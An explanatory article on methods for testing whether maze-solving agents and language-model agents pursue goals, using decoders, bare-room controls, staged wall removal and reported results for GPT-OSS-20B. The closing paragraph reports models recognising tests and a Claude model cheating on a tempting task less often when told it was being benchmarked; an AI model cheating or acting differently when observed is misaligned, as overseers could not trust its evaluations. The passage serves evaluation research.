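A decoder is a program that extracts information from a network's activity, such as a map from an agent's memory. It shows that the information is present, but the agent may not use it. A camera image also contains enough information to work out where many of the walls are, even though no route has been planned from it. A decoder can combine activations in ways that the agent's network never does, especially if the decoder is a powerful network. This is one reason to prefer simple decoders, such as the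 one Wijmans and colleagues used for collisions. A tester should also try the same decoder on an untrained network and on the agent's raw observations. If it does equally well there, training did not create the information.

Such information can be hard to interpret, as in the case of the agents that learned to use a gap in a wall. Liu and Borisyuk compared the networks' activity in episodes where the agent later went through the gap with their activity in episodes where it took the long way. The activity already differed before the agent entered the corridor, even though many of the positions were similar. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the network represents the planned route.

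The activity could also have differed because the agent sees different things in the two kinds of episode, since the pink wall is there only when the gap is closed. To rule this out, the researchers made every other agent repeat one agent's recorded actions, so that all the networks received the same views. The activity still differed by route, and the difference grew with training.

This control leaves some doubt about the word "planned", because the agents were following someone else's actions. Even in the same spot, an agent heading for the gap may face a different way from one heading for the entrance, so the activity may partly reflect the agent's direction or recent turns. The difference also kept growing in agents that already used the gap about 90% of the time, so a clearer signal did not always bring an obvious change in behaviour.

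Another result suggests that agents develop stronger signals for things they use. Some of the network's nodes were active in different places depending on whether the pink wall was there. Early in training, this sensitivity was greater in agents that often saw the wall. By the end, it was greater in agents that had seen the wall less often but had learned to use the gap. This is only a correlation. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that later work disable the sensitive nodes to test whether the agents need them.

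A similar test could show whether the blind agent uses its map. The tester would change the agent's memory so that the decoder showed a wall across an open doorway, then let the agent continue. If the agent took another route, and an equally large random change to its memory had no such effect, the altered information probably guided its path. If it still walked through the doorway, the part of the memory that the decoder reads may not affect its route, however accurate the map is.

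## When an unfamiliar scene misleads the tester

Editing an agent's memory, like emptying a room, puts the network in a situation that never arose in training. A sceptic can raise this objection to almost any result from a stripped-down scene. A policy has to output an action for every observation, but training adjusted its outputs only for the scenes it was trained on. In a bare room, the action may therefore depend on accidents of how the network handles strange input, though the path can still look purposeful. If a network happens to favour "up" and "right" whenever the picture contains few walls, the agent will walk to the top-right corner and stay there, even if it does nothing of the kind in a maze. The tester would then have an accurate description of the agent's behaviour, but only for a kind of room where it will never be used.

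A bare room is very different from the mazes the mouse was trained on. According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, each of those mazes has exactly one shortest route between any two squares. A two-by-two patch of open floor would have two shortest routes between its opposite corners, so the mouse never saw one in training. A bare room of 13 by 13 cells contains 144 such patches, counting overlaps. Moving the cheese is a much smaller change, because the corridors stay the same.

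The objection covers four possibilities, which call for different checks:

- The agent can no longer function, so it gets stuck or moves aimlessly.
- It functions, but with a different strategy from the one it uses in mazes.
- Its memory is in a state that training never produced.
- It behaves as it does in mazes, but several strategies fit its path and the tester has picked the wrong one.

Suppose a tester puts a mouse in the bottom-left corner of a bare 13-by-13 room without cheese, and it goes straight to the top-right corner. In training, the cheese was somewhere in the 5-by-5 block at the top right. The tester wants to know whether the mouse also heads for that corner in mazes.

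### A goal in the bare room

The tester first runs a positive control by putting cheese in the same room and checking whether the mouse gets it. The cheese should be inside the 5-by-5 block, because the mouse sometimes ignores cheese elsewhere even in ordinary mazes and could then fail the control for reasons unrelated to the room.

The tester places the cheese on each of the block's 25 squares in turn. A mouse that ignores cheese and takes a shortest route to the corner crosses between five and nine of these squares, so it would collect the cheese by accident in 20% to 36% of the positions. A mouse that succeeds in eight positions has therefore done no better than one that ignores cheese, but 24 successes would clearly show that a mouse can see cheese on open floor and steer towards it.

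If the mouse often fails to find cheese placed in the bare room, the tester should repeat this control in ordinary mazes. If the mouse finds nearly all the cheese there, the bare room is the problem, and the tester can't infer the mouse's strategy from its path in the room without cheese. If the mouse does well in the bare room with cheese, that rules out a general breakdown but little more, because the familiar sight of cheese may trigger behaviour from training that the room without cheese does not.

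Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, saw this kind of breakdown in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that received a grid as text and chose one move at a time. In early trials, they hid most of the grid under "fog", which lifted permanently wherever the agent came within three cells and had a clear view. The model needlessly retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Neither asking it to reason for longer nor showing it its earlier reasoning helped. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, did not walk into walls but otherwise made the same mistakes.

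When the model could see only part of the grid, a wrong turn could mean that it was not pursuing the goal or that it could not cope with the task. The researchers therefore used fully visible grids for their main study. In grids with no inner walls, every move the model made was optimal, so these served as a positive control.

### Removing the walls in stages

A mouse that passes the control may still use one strategy in mazes and another on open floor. The tester can remove the walls a few at a time and look for the point where the mouse's behaviour changes.

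The order of removal matters. Mazes like the mouse's contain two kinds of wall cell, shown here in a 5-by-5 example. A partition (#) blocks the way between two neighbouring places, and a pillar (o) stands where four partitions could meet:

```
. # . . .
. o . o .
. # . # .
. o . o .
. . . # .
```

Removing partitions creates loops but no two-by-two patches of open floor, because every such patch would include a pillar. If the tester removes all the partitions before touching the pillars, loops appear first and open floor later, so the tester can see which of the two affects the mouse.

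A 13-by-13 maze of this type has 97 floor cells, 36 partitions and 36 pillars. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Generate 100 such mazes without cheese.
2. Make five versions of each maze, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the 72 wall cells removed, partitions first.
3. Work out where each candidate strategy would take the mouse in every version.
4. Run the mouse once in every version for 150 steps, which is ample because no route in the original maze is longer than 96, and record whether it spends the last ten steps in the top-right corner.

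The figures in the following table are invented. They show the percentage of runs that end in the corner for three imaginary mice:

| Mouse | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the corner everywhere | 97 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Searches the corridors, but drifts up and right on open floor | 4 | 5 | 4 | 71 | 98 |
| Heads for the corner, but gets lost on open floor | 97 | 95 | 94 | 52 | 11 |

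The first two mice both go to the corner in the bare room, but the second starts doing so only when the pillars begin to disappear, so its trip is an artefact of removing them. A tester who saw only the bare room would also misjudge the third mouse, which seems uninterested in the corner there but goes to it in nearly every ordinary maze. With 100 mazes per stage, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points, so a fall from 97% to 94% could be chance, but a rise from 4% to 71% is far too large to be.

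Real results may be harder to interpret, because a genuine strategy can also produce a sudden change. A mouse that walks straight ahead until something blocks it may stop after two cells in one version and cross the whole room in the next, because one wall is gone. The tester therefore works out the predictions for every stage beforehand.

An average can also hide sudden changes. Suppose each maze contains one wall that the mouse relies on, and the tester removes walls in random order, a quarter of them at each stage. Each stage would remove the crucial wall from another quarter of the mazes, so average success would fall from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, even though the mouse in each maze went from success to failure in a single step. The tester should therefore keep the results for each maze separate. When behaviour changes abruptly between two stages, the tester can find the wall responsible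 by repeating that removal in smaller steps.

### Building up memory in an ordinary maze

The third possibility applies to agents with memory, such as those of Liu and Borisyuk or Wijmans and colleagues, but not to the mouse, which has none. In training, a varied series of walls and turns shaped the numbers in these agents' memory. In a bare room, an agent may receive almost the same observation for dozens of steps, and the numbers may drift to values they never had in a maze.

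To avoid this, the tester can connect an ordinary maze to the bare room with a doorway, start the agent in the maze, and begin measuring when it enters the room. If the agent doesn't find the doorway, the tester can choose its moves until it gets there, while the network keeps processing what the agent senses. Deleting the walls mid-run would be simpler, but the agent would see a sudden change that was also absent from training.

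The tester needs two comparisons. In the first, the tester resets the agent's memory at the doorway to the values it has at the start of every episode. If the agent takes the same path through the room with and without the reset, the state of its memory probably does not explain the path. In the second, the doorway leads to another ordinary maze. If the agent gets lost there too, it has trouble moving from one environment to another, regardless of how it handles open floor.

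The first maze can also influence the test. If its goal was at the top right, the agent may head for the top right of the bare room because it remembers where the goal was. Moving the goal in some of the runs would reveal this.

A tester with access to the network can check directly whether its memory is in an unfamiliar state. For each number in the memory, the tester finds the range that contains 99% of its values in ordinary mazes. The blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues has 3,072 such numbers, so about 31 should be outside their ranges at a typical moment in a maze. If 600 are outside after 50 steps in a bare room, the memory is in a state unlike those it usually reaches in mazes. A count near 31 is only mildly reassuring, since every number can be within its own range while the combination is new.

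### Predicting what the agent does in ordinary mazes

Even if the agent behaves in the bare room exactly as it does in mazes, the tester may misread its path. In Langosco and colleagues' game with keys and chests, for example, the agent's picture includes an inventory in the top-right corner, which displays the keys it is carrying. When there were more keys than chests, the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in this display instead of opening the remaining chests. From the path alone, a tester might have concluded that it had learned to go to the top-right corner. In training, chests outnumbered keys, so the agent would seldom have had spare keys to chase.

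To guard against this, the tester can use the strategy inferred from the bare room to predict what the agent will do in ordinary mazes that weren't used to infer it. Nothing in these mazes is unfamiliar, so strange input can't explain the result. In this example, the tester thinks the mouse heads for the top-right corner, but it might instead take whichever passage at each junction starts out most nearly up and to the right. The two strategies predict different moves wherever the route to the corner begins with a move left or down.

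Suppose the tester examines one junction in each of 200 mazes, again with invented numbers:

| | Junctions | Mouse turns as a corner-seeker would | Mouse turns as the rival strategy predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies agree | 160 | 148 | 148 |
| Strategies disagree | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| All junctions | 200 | 182 (91%) | 154 (77%) |

The rival strategy is right at 77% of all junctions, but at the 40 junctions where it disagrees with corner-seeking, it is right only 15% of the time, compared with 85% for corner-seeking. The tester should report results for these 40 junctions separately, because a large number of easy junctions can make almost any sensible strategy look good.

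If the inferred strategy predicts the mouse's behaviour in mazes poorly, the tester should present it only as a description of behaviour in bare rooms. The strategy may still be partly right, because where the mouse goes depends on the situation, and a rule that holds when there is no cheese may fail in mazes where cheese is nearby.

Ordinary mazes can't show which strategy an agent learned if all the candidate strategies produce the same behavior in them. For example, if the cheese was always in the corner during training, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner take the same path. The tester then has to make the smallest change that separates the strategies, such as moving the cheese and leaving the walls in place.

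### From small maze networks to language models

The mouse's network has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a single kind of maze. GPT-OSS-20B has about 20 billion parameters and learned largely from text. The mouse tends to go to the top right because the cheese was there in training, so there is no reason to expect the same habit in a language model.

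Arghal and colleagues tested for habits of this kind by rotating their grids 90 degrees, reflecting them, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a grid harder to solve. They found no statistically significant difference in the model's performance across 300 pairs of grids. A mouse that always runs to the top-right corner would have done much worse whenever the change moved the goal out of that corner.

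The checks carry over to language models better than the mouse's particular habits do, although they need some adjustment. A tester can judge how unfamiliar a bare room is to the mouse by comparing it with the mazes the mouse trained on. What counts as familiar to a language model is much less clear. Arghal and colleagues suspect that their models failed in the fog because the models had not trained on similar problems. If so, ordinary mazes are unfamiliar to them too. A tester can still predict a model's behaviour in new mazes, but should choose mazes like those the model will meet in use.

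Arghal and colleagues also tested the model at six densities of wall, from open grids to mazes without loops. They generated new grids for each density instead of thinning out the same ones, and the goal was always present. To see how the model might have represented each grid, they trained a decoder to reconstruct it from the model's activity. They then checked how many of the model's wrong moves would have been right on this decoded map. The table gives averages over five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15:

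| Wall density | Optimal moves | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | No wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze without loops) | 66.6% | 37.4% |

The largest drop comes at the last step, partly because random moves are less likely to be right in a maze. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so random moves would be right up to half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move is right, so random moves would score 25%. The model still did worse in the maze after allowing for this difference. Its score of 66.6% is 55% of the way from the random score to a perfect one, while in the open grid it scored 100%.

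The model could have achieved its perfect score in the open grid with at least two strategies. It might plan a route around any walls, or it might move towards the goal and ignore them. The denser grids help distinguish these strategies. A model that ignored walls would get stuck against one in a maze and would probably score far below 66.6%, so GPT-OSS-20B must account for walls at least some of the time.

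The agent may still overlook many of the walls. The decoded maps showed the rough positions of the agent and the goal but were less reliable about walls, and in the sparser grids most of the wrong moves would have been right if these maps had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal. The maps are weaker evidence than the moves, because a decoder error can also make a wrong move look right. When the researchers directly altered the model's activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

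A language model can also bring associations from text to an object in a simple scene. In one grid, the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. This made the task easier and the key useless, yet the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

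Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A tester could check this by replacing the key with an object without that association, such as a pebble, and leaving the rest of the grid unchanged. Counting how often the model takes the same route when nothing is there would also help show whether it prefers that route for another reason. A description of the test should include the wording of the instructions as well as the contents of the grid, because the instructions are part of a language model's input.

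Arghal and colleagues studied one model in detail and leave open whether the results hold for others. Their remarks about stronger models may already be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced a much newer model in September 2026, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive environments. That score makes a general inability to cope with new scenes less likely in the latest models, but only a positive control in the fog would show whether they can handle it.

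Newer models may also recognise that a bare grid is a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment on a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. A tester can run the same grid with and without such a line. If the line changes the model's path, even the path without it may not show what the model would do outside a test.
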